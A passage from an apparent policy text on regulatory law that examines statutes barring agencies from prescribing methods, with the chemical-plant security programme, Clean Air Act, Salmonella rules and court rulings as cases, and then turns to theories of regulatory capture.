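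The study of OSHA's rules is less open to this objection because it reported failures as well. But it covered mostly controversial rules, and it classed only two of the eight as technology-forcing. One of those succeeded and the other failed, which is too little evidence to estimate how often such rules succeed. The Office of Technology Assessment was surprised how little anyone knew about the effects of OSHA's standards after more than two decades of argument. It wanted OSHA to collect such results routinely, but doubted that the agency's budget would allow it.

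## Statutes that stop a regulator from prescribing a method

OSHA limited vinyl chloride to 1 part per million, but it could also have required plants to install particular equipment. Congress hasn't given every agency that freedom. It bars some agencies from requiring particular methods, lets others require a method only where they can't measure the result, and gives others no power to require anything.

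An agency banned from prescribing a method could require that any leak from the waterworks' chlorine tank stop within ten seconds, but it couldn't tell the operator to switch to bleach. An agency with conditional permission could require a particular valve if nobody had a workable way to measure the leak. An agency with no binding power could recommend bleach, but the operator could ignore it.

The federal government regulated security at chemical plants from 2006 until July 2023 under a statute that barred it from prescribing a method. Since then it has had no general programme of binding rules for security at these plants.

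### Five years of argument over safer chemicals

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, members of Congress worried that terrorists might blow up a tank of poisonous gas near a city or steal chemicals for a bomb. They had some reason to worry, since one of the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 was a chemical engineer who had ordered ingredients on his employer's stationery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2006).

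In October 2001 Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill that would have required plants to hold less of their most dangerous chemicals, on the theory that this would make the plants less attractive to attackers. James Conrad, whose history of the dispute in The Federal Lawyer (2008) is sympathetic to industry, complains that the bill contained nothing about detecting or delaying attackers. The bill would also have put the EPA in charge, and manufacturers didn't want EPA officials second-guessing their process engineers.

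Later bills assigned the job to the new Department of Homeland Security, but neither side would compromise on inherently safer processes. In March 2006 Senator Frank Lautenberg, with Joe Biden and Barack Obama among his co-sponsors, proposed that owners use safer technology "to the maximum extent practicable." A rival bill that relied on performance standards stalled when the chairman of the Senate environment committee objected to its coverage of water plants.

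A month before the elections, Congress settled the matter with a page-and-a-half provision in the department's annual spending bill. The American Chemistry Council and the Bush administration supported the provision. The committees that normally handled the subject let it bypass them in exchange for having it expire in three years.

The text, known as section 550, required the department to issue "risk-based performance standards", which become stricter as the risk at a site rises. Each site could choose its own security measures. The department could reject a site's plan for failing to meet the standards, but not "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure."

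### What the ban prevented

The department's rule took effect in June 2007. Sites that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it, and the department sorted those it considered high-risk into four tiers. Each of these sites then had to assess its weak points and write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fencing, access, cybersecurity and background checks. If a site disobeyed an order to comply, the department could fine it or shut it down.

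Suppose a company keeps 20 railcars of chlorine beside a suburb and plans to protect them with a fence, cameras and guards. The department's engineers think it should keep only two. If the planned security meets the standards, the department has to approve the plan, because it can't reject a plan for lacking a particular measure, such as removing the other 18 railcars.

Unions, advocacy groups and some members of Congress asked the Department of Homeland Security to make sites at least analyse safer chemicals in their plans. The department answered in its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) that the ban covered inherently safer technology, though sites were free to consider it. Four months earlier, the Congressional Research Service had described section 550 as not addressing the question. By December 2014 it agreed with the department, concluding in *Chemical Facility Security*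 that the department could not require a site to adopt safer technology or even to consider it.

The department might have got around the ban with a standard that sites could meet only by keeping smaller stocks, such as a requirement that a successful attack cause no harm beyond the site's boundary. A site could guarantee that by keeping no poisonous gas, but not by posting guards. The Federal Lawyer reports that the department thought it had no power to set such a standard either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which also can't prescribe designs, did propose a standard of this kind for table saws.

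The ban also affected the department's advice. In October 2008 the department published draft guidance on how to meet the 18 standards. Some companies feared that inspectors would treat the guidance as a checklist and objected to numbers such as the share of vehicles a site should search. Others wanted to know what "sufficient delay" meant. The department defined a few terms but removed every numerical benchmark that wasn't already in its regulations, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Summary of Public Comments Received on the Draft Risk Based Performance Standards*.

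Requiring a site to search a certain share of vehicles arguably prescribes a method, but the department also removed numbers that described results, such as response times. Without a number like the ten-second criterion for the chlorine tank, a site had to guess how much delay was enough, and the inspector had to decide whether the guess was right.

### What the programme achieved

The programme started badly. In 2006 the department had no chemical security office and no inspectors. By November 2011 it had received about 4,200 security plans and approved none of them. An internal review blamed poor record-keeping, staff badly matched to their jobs and the lack of a working inspection process.

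The performance-based rule probably made approvals slower. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that performance-based security is likely to be harder to assess than prescribed measures, and inspectors had to take a ten-week course. Many plans also lacked the detail the department needed to judge them. Approvals then sped up, reaching 1,366 by December 2014.

Some sites never reported to the department. The West Fertilizer Company in Texas had told the EPA and the state about its chemicals but not the department, which reportedly learned of them only after the plant exploded in April 2013. A design standard would have had the same problem, because an agency can't inspect a site it doesn't know about.

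Even with the ban, the programme gave companies a reason to use fewer dangerous chemicals, because a site that cut its stock could move to a lower tier or leave the programme. By December 2014, more than 3,000 sites had reduced or removed their chemicals and no longer counted as high-risk, compared with about 3,700 still in the programme. This is good evidence that a regulator can encourage safer processes without requiring them. But it is unclear how many sites acted because of the programme, since ordinary business decisions and mistaken filings also reduced the number of regulated sites.

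Under this incentive, an owner would still choose guards and fences if they were cheaper than changing the process. That price comparison leaves out most of the harm a release would do to the neighbours, as it does for refineries that use hydrofluoric acid.

The ban may have mattered less than the argument in Congress suggested, because the department had misjudged which sites it would be regulating. It expected to regulate 62 percent of them mainly because an attack could release a chemical at the site. By 2012 the figure was 13 percent, or 455 sites, and the rest were regulated because someone might steal or divert their chemicals. The neighbours of those 455 sites had the most to gain from a safer process, although smaller stocks also leave less to steal.

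For many other people who lived near tanks, an exemption was a bigger obstacle than the ban. Congress had exempted drinking water and wastewater plants from the programme, including any waterworks with a chlorine tank. A department official testified in 2011 that about 6,000 of these plants would probably have held enough chemicals to be covered.

By 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 sites. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Chemical Security* (September 2026) that the programme's inspectors had found unmonitored alarm systems and employees without background checks. The department had also checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches. The checks cost about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. That would be cheap if even one of the 13 had been planning an attack, but a match doesn't prove that anyone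 was.

Nobody knows whether the programme prevented an attack. Attacks on American chemical plants were very rare before it existed, so a period without attacks is weak evidence that it worked. GAO also found the old inspection data too unreliable to analyse.

### When the power to bind expired

The Obama administration asked for regulators to be able to require safer technology at sites in the top two tiers, if it was feasible and clearly improved security. Congress instead kept the ban in a new law passed in December 2014, which also gave the programme another expiry date.

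In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reports that Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the Senate left for its summer break. The day before the deadline, a supporter pleaded with senators not to let the programme lapse over "a completely unrelated bill about the inside workings of Congress", in remarks recorded by Vote Smart. The authority expired on July 28, and as of September 2026 Congress had not restored it.

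The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that ran the programme, is still required by a 2021 law to help chemical plant owners understand their risks and to "recommend security measures." But it can't make sites report their chemicals, so it no longer has a reliable way to tell which sites are high-risk. It also can't require a security plan or penalise a site for lacking one.

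The remaining programme, ChemLock, is voluntary and offers free advice and training. CISA has ended most of its on-site assessments after the number of staff working directly on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later.

Companies also lost the ability to have names checked against the watchlist, which only the government can do. The representatives GAO interviewed called the end of these checks their most serious security problem. GAO recommended a voluntary version, but the department rejected it in August 2026. Industry groups have supported reviving the whole programme, according to 3E, a company that sells chemical safety services. They had bargained for rules that let them choose the method, and most did not want to lose the rules altogether.

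### Limits with an exception

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which covers new and modified sources of air pollution such as power stations and refineries, has a more careful version of the ban. The EPA identifies the best proven system for reducing emissions, taking cost into account, and sets a limit that a plant using that system could meet. But section 111(b)(5) does not authorize the EPA to make a plant "install and operate any particular technological system of continuous emission reduction."

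Section 111(h) lets the EPA set a "design, equipment, work practice, or operational standard" where it is "not feasible to prescribe or enforce a standard of performance." This exception applies if the pollution can't be sent through a stack or pipe built for the purpose, or if measuring it is impractical for technical or economic reasons. A refinery, for instance, has thousands of valves and pumps that can each leak a little vapour. The EPA can require the refinery to look for leaks and repair them, which is easier than limiting the total leakage and trying to measure it.

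Two further provisions prevent the exception from blocking new technology. If anyone proves that another method would cut emissions at least as much, the EPA must permit it. The agency must also return to a performance standard once that becomes feasible.

Section 550 had no such exception, although a chemical site's ability to withstand a terrorist attack is much harder to measure than the leak from a valve. With a similar exception, the department could at least have argued for requiring smaller chemical stocks at the most dangerous sites.

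The vehicle safety law of 1966 defines a motor vehicle safety standard, in the current wording, as "a minimum standard for motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment performance." The standard must be "stated in objective terms." The law makes no exception for results that the agency can't measure. But because the definition includes equipment, a standard can cover a single part, and the definition hasn't kept the road safety agency from requiring seat belts.

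The workplace safety law of 1970 states only a preference for performance standards. Section 6(b)(5), which covers toxic materials and other harmful agents, directs OSHA to express a standard in terms of "objective criteria and of the performance desired" whenever practicable. The law's definition of a standard includes "practices, means, methods, operations, or processes", so OSHA can also require a method.

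| Statute | Permitted form of rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical security law, 2006 to 2023 | Performance standards, which each site meets through its own security plan | The department could reject a weak plan, but not because the site kept a dangerous chemical. |
| Clean Air Act, section 111 | A performance standard, or a design or work-practice standard where a performance standard isn't feasible | The EPA can base a limit on a technology without requiring it, and can prescribe methods for leaks it can't practically measure. |
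| Vehicle safety law | A minimum performance standard for a vehicle or its equipment | The road safety agency needs objective criteria, but can regulate a single part. |
| Workplace safety law | Performance criteria for harmful agents whenever practicable, and methods where needed | OSHA can require equipment or work practices. |
| CISA's duties to chemical plants since July 2023 | Recommendations only | A site can ignore them without penalty. |

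### Why legislatures write such limits

One reason is that legislators doubt the agency's expertise. This argument is strongest for Section 550, since in 2006 the department had nobody who could tell a chemical company how to redesign its process. Even chemical engineers had no agreed way to compare processes. The Federal Lawyer gives the example of weighing the danger of an explosion against a possible risk of cancer. The department's early record suggests that the doubts were justified. In 2011 its staff traced a fault in the tool that ranked sites by risk, and the review that followed cut the number of sites in the top tier from 219 to 102. With mistakes like these, the department might well have ordered expensive changes at the wrong plants.

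But an agency can hire experts, and the ban was still in place in 2023. The argument also does little to justify barring regulators from making sites consider safer technology, because the company's own engineers would do the analysis. In 2005, New Jersey required some plants to consider it and let them explain why a change wasn't feasible. In a 2011 industry survey, about two-thirds of the respondents that had assessed alternative chemicals or processes found them technically unfeasible. The industry has a stake in the answer, but the figure still suggests that a fair number of plants would find a workable alternative if they looked.

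Legislators may also want to protect competition. If the EPA required one make of pollution control, its manufacturer could raise the price. Section 111(b)(5) keeps the market open to rivals, at least where more than one device can meet the limit. This reason fits section 550 less well, because storing less chlorine is not a patented method. A stronger concern about competition under section 550 was that small companies would struggle to pay for a new process that large rivals could afford. Congress could have addressed this by helping small companies pay or by limiting the requirement to the highest-risk sites.

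The history of section 550 most clearly supports bargaining as the reason for its ban on prescribing a method. For five years, manufacturers had blocked any requirement to use safer processes, and without the ban Congress would probably not have passed a law in 2006. A department official had testified in 2005 that about a fifth of the more hazardous plants had neither joined an industry security code nor come under the port security law. Section 550 benefited the public by letting the government inspect such plants and, if necessary, close them.

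Under this bargain, the people living near the plants went without the protection that a smaller stock of chemicals would have given them. The expiry date could have helped them, because each renewal was a chance to lift the ban as the department gained experience. But the programme also needed a new vote every few years to continue.

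## Narrow readings of a statute and their effects

Congress clearly barred the Department of Homeland Security from requiring safer chemicals. Most statutes are less clear about how far an agency's power extends. A narrow reading gives the agency less power than the statute's words could support. The agency may adopt such a reading itself, or a court may impose it. Either way, the effect can be the same as that of an explicit ban, even though legislators never voted for one.

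### Cleaner coal for a new power station

Prairie State Generating Company planned a 1,500-megawatt power station on top of a coal seam in southern Illinois. A conveyor belt would carry coal from the mine, which held enough to supply the plant for 30 years. But the coal was high in sulfur, which forms sulfur dioxide when it burns. Low-sulfur coal would have had to come from mines more than a thousand miles away.

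Under the Clean Air Act, a large new plant must have the "best available control technology" for each regulated pollutant. The Act defines this as the emission limit a plant can achieve with available methods, and lists "clean fuels" among them. Environmental groups led by the Sierra Club argued that the EPA therefore had to decide whether low-sulfur coal was the best way to control the plant's pollution.

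The EPA disagreed. Its Environmental Appeals Board, which hears challenges to permits, ruled in August 2006 that the applicant decides what to build and the agency then looks for the best controls for that project. Prairie State had proposed a plant fed by its own mine, so the board thought using coal from elsewhere would "redefine" the plant's basic design. The policy against "redefining the source," as lawyers call it, goes back at least to a 1990 draft EPA manual. It has an exception for companies that deliberately design a plant so that pollution controls won't work.

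A federal appeals court upheld the permit in August 2007. Writing for the court in *Sierra Club v. EPA*, Judge Richard Posner (2007) worried that the environmentalists' argument had no clear limit. Nuclear fuel is also clean, he reasoned, so the EPA might have to consider telling a coal company to build a nuclear plant or dam the Mississippi. The Sierra Club conceded that this would go too far but proposed no other limit.

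Posner also saw a problem with the EPA's position, because the words "clean fuels" would have no effect if every change of fuel counted as a redesign. He thought a plant buying high-sulfur coal from a distant mine would have to consider cleaner coal if it could burn that coal with only the usual adjustments. Prairie State, however, would have needed a rail spur and unloading equipment in place of its conveyor belt. He called this a borderline case and, citing Chevron, left the decision to the agency.

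The power station opened in 2012. The EPA might have approved the same plant even under the broader reading, because the Act requires it to consider cost, and it could have found that hauling coal a thousand miles was too expensive. Under the narrow reading, it never had to make the comparison. The narrow reading also gave applicants some control over their obligations, since a company that builds its plant around a dirty fuel has fewer alternatives to study than one that buys fuel on the open market. By the same logic, a waterworks that described its project as "disinfection with chlorine gas" would never have to consider bleach.

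The Sierra Club could also have invoked a separate provision of the Act, which directs the EPA to consider alternatives that members of the public suggest, but it had not done so. This duty is weaker than having to set the limit at what the best technology can achieve.

### Salmonella in ground beef

In the Prairie State case, a court let an agency read its own power narrowly. Six years earlier, another court had imposed a narrow reading on the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which wanted to enforce a performance standard.

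Companies can't legally sell meat until inspectors from the U.S. Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) have passed it, so a plant that loses its inspectors has to close. Under rules that FSIS adopted in 1996, a plant would lose them if it failed three consecutive series of tests for Salmonella. A beef grinder passed if no more than 7.5 percent of its samples contained the bacteria, and it could choose how to meet that limit, which FSIS had based on the national average.

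Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, failed its first two series of Salmonella tests. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), FSIS found Salmonella in 47 percent of the first series of samples and 20.8 percent of the second, although the company's own tests on parallel samples gave 7.5 percent, which would just have passed. When the company was about to fail a third time, in October 1999, it promised to meet the standard within 180 days but didn't explain how. FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors, and Supreme Beef sued on the day they were due to leave.

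The case depended on one clause of the Federal Meat Inspection Act. Meat is adulterated, and FSIS must refuse to pass it, if a company has prepared, packed or held it "under insanitary conditions" by which "it may have been rendered injurious to health." The department argued that a high rate of Salmonella in finished beef indicates inadequate controls, because a sanitary plant matches its precautions to the meat it buys. Supreme Beef replied that the bacteria came from beef trimmings it bought from other companies, and the department didn't dispute this.

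The court sided with the company in December 2001. It reasoned that "rendered" implies a change for the worse inside the plant, so the clause doesn't cover bacteria already in the meat on arrival. It held the Salmonella standard invalid because, in Higginbotham's words, "it regulates the procurement of raw materials."

The court was right about what the test measured. Suppose 3 percent of the meat one grinder buys contains Salmonella, and its dirty machines spread the bacteria until 7 percent of the meat is contaminated. A second grinder buys meat that is 20 percent contaminated and handles it so carefully that the figure doesn't rise. The dirty plant passes the test and the clean one fails. But the second plant's meat is more dangerous to people who eat undercooked hamburgers, and the statute is meant to protect their health.

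In 1977, the Second Circuit had read almost the same words more broadly in United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products. It accepted that the Food and Drug Administration could require companies to heat and salt smoked fish in ways that prevent botulism, even though the spores are already in the fish when it reaches the plant. The judges rejected a narrow reading that would undercut the statute's purpose. They still held the rule invalid on procedural grounds, because the agency had not disclosed the scientific data behind it or properly answered the comments it received. Higginbotham saw no conflict with this decision, because the heating takes place inside the plant.

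He reads the words as allowing a rule about how a plant processes food but not a limit on the finished food. The chemical security law did the reverse, allowing regulators to set standards for results but barring them from prescribing methods. A regulator that prefers performance standards therefore has to check that its statute lets it enforce them.

### What happened to the Salmonella standards

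FSIS kept testing after 2001 but lost its main penalty. It can still suspend inspection at a plant with poor sanitation or a defective safety plan. If a plant's only problem is too many positive samples, FSIS checks whether the plant has taken suitable precautions, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025). The ground beef standard hasn't changed since 1996.

Senator Tom Harkin introduced a bill to restore the agency's power. The American Meat Institute opposed it as something that "Congress has rejected twice before," according to the PBS documentary series Frontline. The bill did not become law.

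The court's decision probably explains only part of the problem. Salmonella became less common in raw poultry after 1996, but the rate of human infection stayed about the same for two decades, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *FSIS Proposed Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products*. FSIS estimates that chicken and turkey cause about 168,000 Salmonella illnesses a year. One possible reason the infection rate did not fall is that the standards count samples with any Salmonella, so a plant can improve its score without reducing the heavy contamination or the particular strains that make most people ill.

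In 2024 FSIS tried to get round the Supreme Beef ruling by treating Salmonella itself as making a product adulterated, so that it wouldn't matter whether the bacteria came from the plant or the supplier. Courts and regulators had long assumed that Salmonella doesn't make a product adulterated, because cooking kills it. In 1974 a federal appeals court wrote that American housewives "normally are not ignorant or stupid" and knew how to cook meat, a line that the Consumer Federation of America called misogynist and at odds with the data even then. By 2024 the statutory words "injurious to health" had not changed, but FSIS had better evidence of how people cook, including studies showing that many judge chicken by its colour instead of using a thermometer.

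FSIS started with raw breaded stuffed chicken, which looks cooked when it isn't. In May 2024, it determined in *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024) that these products are adulterated if they contain at least one colony-forming unit (roughly one live bacterium) of Salmonella per gram. In August it proposed a limit for most other raw chicken and for ground turkey. A product would be illegal if it contained at least ten units per gram and any detectable amount of a strain that FSIS had listed as especially dangerous.

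The August proposal also required slaughter plants to test for microbes near the start of processing and again after chilling. This would have helped address the weakness the court found in 2001, because comparing the two results shows what the plant itself does to the meat.

Neither limit is in use. In January 2025 two congressmen introduced a bill to stop the department finalising the August proposal, according to Daily Intake's *Bill proposed to block USDA from using funds* (2025). FSIS withdrew the proposal that April. It had received 7,089 comments, most of them from letter-writing campaigns, and legal authority was among the issues that attracted the most comments, according to the notice in the Federal Register. The National Chicken Council, an industry group, considered the proposal legally unsound, according to The National Provisioner's *USDA FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella rule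 for raw poultry* (2025). FSIS wrote that the comments had raised important issues and that it wanted to reconsider its approach, but it did not claim that it lacked the power.

The determination on stuffed chicken still stands, but FSIS has twice postponed the testing that would enforce it, the second time without setting a new date. FSIS gave its reasons in *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025). A sample with 0.9 units of Salmonella per gram, just under the limit, has a 75 percent chance of failing the test, and one with 0.5 units has a 40 percent chance. FSIS had never before enforced a numerical limit for Salmonella in raw poultry.

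FSIS could reduce this difficulty by acting only after two failed tests. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly penalising a product with 0.5 units would fall from 40 to 16 percent. At 0.9 units it would still be 56 percent, but that product is nearly as contaminated as an illegal one. Some illegal products would get through under this rule. Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, called the delay unfounded and asked for the data behind it (Beach, 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*).

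The department's most recent step is a voluntary pilot project announced in June 2026. A participating poultry plant can measure Salmonella at points throughout its process or add its own controls to its safety plan, and it may ask to do less of the routine sampling (The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026)).

### A bigger risk for broad readings

Two Supreme Court decisions have since made it more dangerous for an agency to claim a power that its statute doesn't clearly grant.

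West Virginia v. EPA (2022) concerned section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which bases emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction." In 2015 the EPA decided that the best system for existing coal plants included shifting generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. In 2019, under President Trump, it repealed that rule and argued that the statute covers only measures at the plant. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2021, but the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the EPA could not base its limits on a shift to other kinds of plant.

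The majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance to point to "clear congressional authorization" rather than just a plausible reading of vague words. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had chosen a broad word like "system" so that the EPA could deal with problems nobody foresaw.

Under the major questions doctrine, the legal risk of a rule grows with its size. An order to one waterworks to switch to bleach would hardly raise a major question. Requiring all 43 refineries with hydrofluoric acid units to convert could cost as much as $38.7 billion, based on the EPA's highest estimate of $900 million each, and refiners would certainly argue that it raised one. The Supreme Court has never said how much a rule must cost to raise a major question, so the EPA could not be sure in advance whether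 the courts would agree.

Loper Bright (2024) affects smaller rules too. If eight of ten judges think an agency's reading of a vague clause is reasonable, but only four think it is the best one, the agency would have won before eight of them under Chevron and now wins before four. If it loses, it has wasted the years it spent on the rule, and it may be left with a precedent like Supreme Beef. The Court left agencies some room where Congress has given them discretion, for example by using a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable."

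The decision also threatens narrow readings. The Court said that past rulings based on Chevron remain in force, so the Prairie State ruling still stands. But Posner settled a borderline case by deferring to the EPA. A judge facing the same dispute for the first time today would have to decide independently whether coal from another mine is a "clean fuel," and might well conclude that it is.

In 2025, courts rejected one agency's broad reading of its statute and accepted another's. In January the Sixth Circuit struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing traffic. Under Chevron, another appeals court had accepted the commission's broad reading in 2016 and its narrow reading in 2019. The Sixth Circuit decided that the narrow reading was correct, and a future commission can't simply return to the broad one.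 In March the Supreme Court upheld, by 7 to 2, a rule that treats some kits for making guns at home as firearms, so courts can still accept a broad reading if they think the statute's words support it.

Agencies have also used the two decisions to argue that they lack power. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the basis for its climate rules on cars. It argued that the Clean Air Act had never authorized it to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act.

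### Dropping a rule without considering air bags

An agency that drops a safety rule for policy reasons has to satisfy a different legal test. The leading case is Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983).

In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to protect people in the front seats without relying on them to buckle up. Either air bags or automatic seat belts would meet the standard. The department expected manufacturers to put air bags in about 60 percent of new cars and estimated that the rule could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

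The manufacturers instead planned to install automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. In 1981 the road safety agency repealed the requirement before it took effect, reasoning that many people would detach the belts and that the rule might save few lives.

All nine justices found the repeal unlawful because the agency had not discussed requiring air bags, which already met its standard. Even if the agency was right about the belts, that was a reason to consider air bags. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, since people who don't fasten ordinary belts may not bother to detach automatic ones. The other four thought a new administration was entitled to weigh that evidence differently.

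The ruling required the agency only to consider air bags and explain its decision, not to mandate them. The agency issued a new rule in 1984, to be phased in from the 1987 model year, and in 1991 Congress made air bags compulsory. The case also shows that a performance standard can fail because firms choose the weakest method that complies, and that the regulator may then have to prohibit that method.

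An agency that says it has no authority to act can avoid much of this work, because a court will then ask mainly whether the agency is right about the law. If it is, the agency doesn't need to compare alternatives. This makes the claim tempting to officials who would rather not act, but a court can set the decision aside if they are wrong about the law.

### Testing a claim of no authority

Four questions help to show how much such a claim is worth:

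1. Does the text exclude the power?
2. Would a court probably say that it does?
3. Has the agency asked the legislature for the power?
4. Does the agency read its other powers as narrowly?

Sometimes a statute's text settles whether an agency has a power. Homeland Security officials were right that they couldn't require smaller chemical stocks. The EPA had a much weaker case in Prairie State, because the Clean Air Act names clean fuels as a method of control. When a statute doesn't mention a power, it is harder to tell whether the agency has it, because Congress often grants powers in general terms.

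When a statute is ambiguous, the likely reaction of the courts matters. In 2007 the EPA could probably have won with either reading, because Posner's court deferred to it on a question he considered close. The agency therefore chose its reading, even if it presented that reading as the meaning of the statute. An official who refuses to attempt a very expensive rule today has a better excuse, but it is still fair to ask for the legal analysis, including the contrary cases.

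When an agency says it lacks a power, asking Congress for it is good evidence of sincerity. The Obama administration did this when it sought authority to require safer technology at the most dangerous chemical sites. Failing to ask is only weak evidence of insincerity, because an agency that thinks it may already have the power takes a risk by asking. If Congress refuses, a court could count the refusal against the agency. In West Virginia v. EPA, the majority counted it against the EPA that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes. Opposing a bill that would provide the missing power is stronger evidence of insincerity than failing to ask for it.

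It is hard to judge whether an agency applies a narrow reading of its statute consistently. In February 2026 the USDA proposed to let some poultry and pork plants run their processing lines faster. It also proposed to stop requiring plants to submit statements about worker safety, because these "fall outside USDA's statutory authority," according to Tulsa Today's *USDA Action To Lower Food Costs* (2026). This is plausible, since the inspection laws are mainly about whether food is wholesome and correctly labelled, and OSHA regulates workplaces. But the department justified the faster lines partly by the price of groceries, which isn't obviously a concern of those laws either.

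That comparison doesn't prove bad faith, because an agency needs clearer authority to impose a duty than to relax one, and it can reasonably consider costs when it decides how strict to be. A long record of reading its powers broadly whenever it wants to relax a rule and narrowly whenever someone asks for a stricter one would be more convincing. The statute would then probably not be the real reason for the narrow readings, but it would take other evidence to tell whether the reason was industry influence or an administration's sincere dislike of regulation.

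### The defence of restraint

Supporters of narrow readings have a good democratic argument. Voters elect legislators, not EPA staff, and an agency that stretches its statute can impose a measure that Congress considered and rejected. It can also break a bargain with industry, which makes later laws harder to negotiate. If the Department of Homeland Security had written a standard that plants could meet only by storing smaller amounts of chemicals, manufacturers would have had less reason to accept the next law.

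But legislators also vote for broad words. Congress included "clean fuels" in the definition of control technology, and an agency that gives the phrase as little effect as possible isn't obviously deferring to Congress. If restraint means respecting elected lawmakers, an agency should choose the most accurate reading, even though it will sometimes be broad.

A reading that is too narrow is also harder to correct than one that is too broad. A company that faces an expensive rule knows what it stands to lose and can sue at once. People who will get food poisoning next year because FSIS can't enforce a limit don't know it yet. Congress could correct either mistake, but those who benefit from the existing reading only have to block a bill, and the reading in Supreme Beef has lasted almost 25 years.

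An agency can decline to regulate more strictly without claiming that the statute prevents it from doing so. The EPA did this when it defended its 2026 proposal on refineries and chemical plants as a policy choice. Its reasons are open to dispute, but critics at least know that officials made the choice and that a later administration could make a different one.

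## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from other explanations

When an agency makes a decision that suits the industry it regulates, critics often call it capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard think people make this charge far too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they say that capture occurs when regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself."

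Under this definition, neither a single bad decision nor a chance benefit to an industry amounts to capture. But an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency, and can use its influence to weaken rules as well as to obtain them. Carpenter and Moss call capture that weakens rules "corrosive", and critics of the refinery and table saw decisions would have to show this kind.

Capture also varies in degree. Suppose the company that runs the waterworks persuades officials to let chlorine flow for twelve seconds after a pipe breaks instead of ten. The neighbours lose some protection but are still much better off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. Capture is strong if the public would be better off abolishing the rule or starting again.

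### How an industry can steer its regulator

The best-known theory of capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the limit on oil imports, which he said cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. The cost was spread over so many people that few had reason to learn about it, while oil companies had much to gain. A well-organised industry can also supply the votes and money that politicians need.

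Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their business, especially over short distances. As he predicted, limits were stricter in states where the average rail journey was short. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Concern for the roads can't easily explain that difference.

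But he also found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, which a legislature that cared only about road damage might also have done. His other test, on when states began to license occupations, gave results that he admitted were "not robust." More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, an economist who later extended the theory, thought it explained trucking regulation and licensing but explained environmental regulation less well. This limitation is serious here because rules on refineries and vinyl chloride impose costs on an industry to protect other people.

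An official's hope of a future job can have the same effect as political pressure. Carpenter and Moss mention a federal telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured industry, then left just over a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. They consider this a good reason to investigate, but the commissioner might have voted the same way without any prospect of a job.

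An industry can also gain influence through the information it supplies. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how this happens in the EPA's rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives, and nothing limits their length. A company with a lot at stake can send technical reports, follow-up letters and petitions for years. Groups with less money can't keep up with the material and drop out, so the agency hears mainly from one side.

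Wagner argues that such "information capture" can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes these cases. People who live near a chlorine tank face the same danger either way, but when there is no intent, changing the procedure would help them more than looking for a culprit.

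Finally, officials may come to see problems as the industry does. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this "cognitive" or "cultural" capture with the older idea that well-organised groups outcompete everyone else. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become more and more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is evidence only of what Olney expected.

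Cultural capture is especially hard to prove, because an official who has absorbed the industry's outlook will defend it sincerely, and the outlook may be correct. An engineer who has worked in a refinery may oppose a conversion because she knows how dangerous the construction work would be. Carpenter and Moss would call a shared outlook capture only if firms deliberately promoted it for their own benefit and the public suffered as a result.

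### Why an industry's approval proves little

Companies often like performance standards because the standards can save them money, even when the regulator isn't captured. In the earlier example of two chemical plants, letting plant B choose its own method saved it $250,000 without making its neighbours less safe, so its owner would have supported that rule however honest the regulator was.

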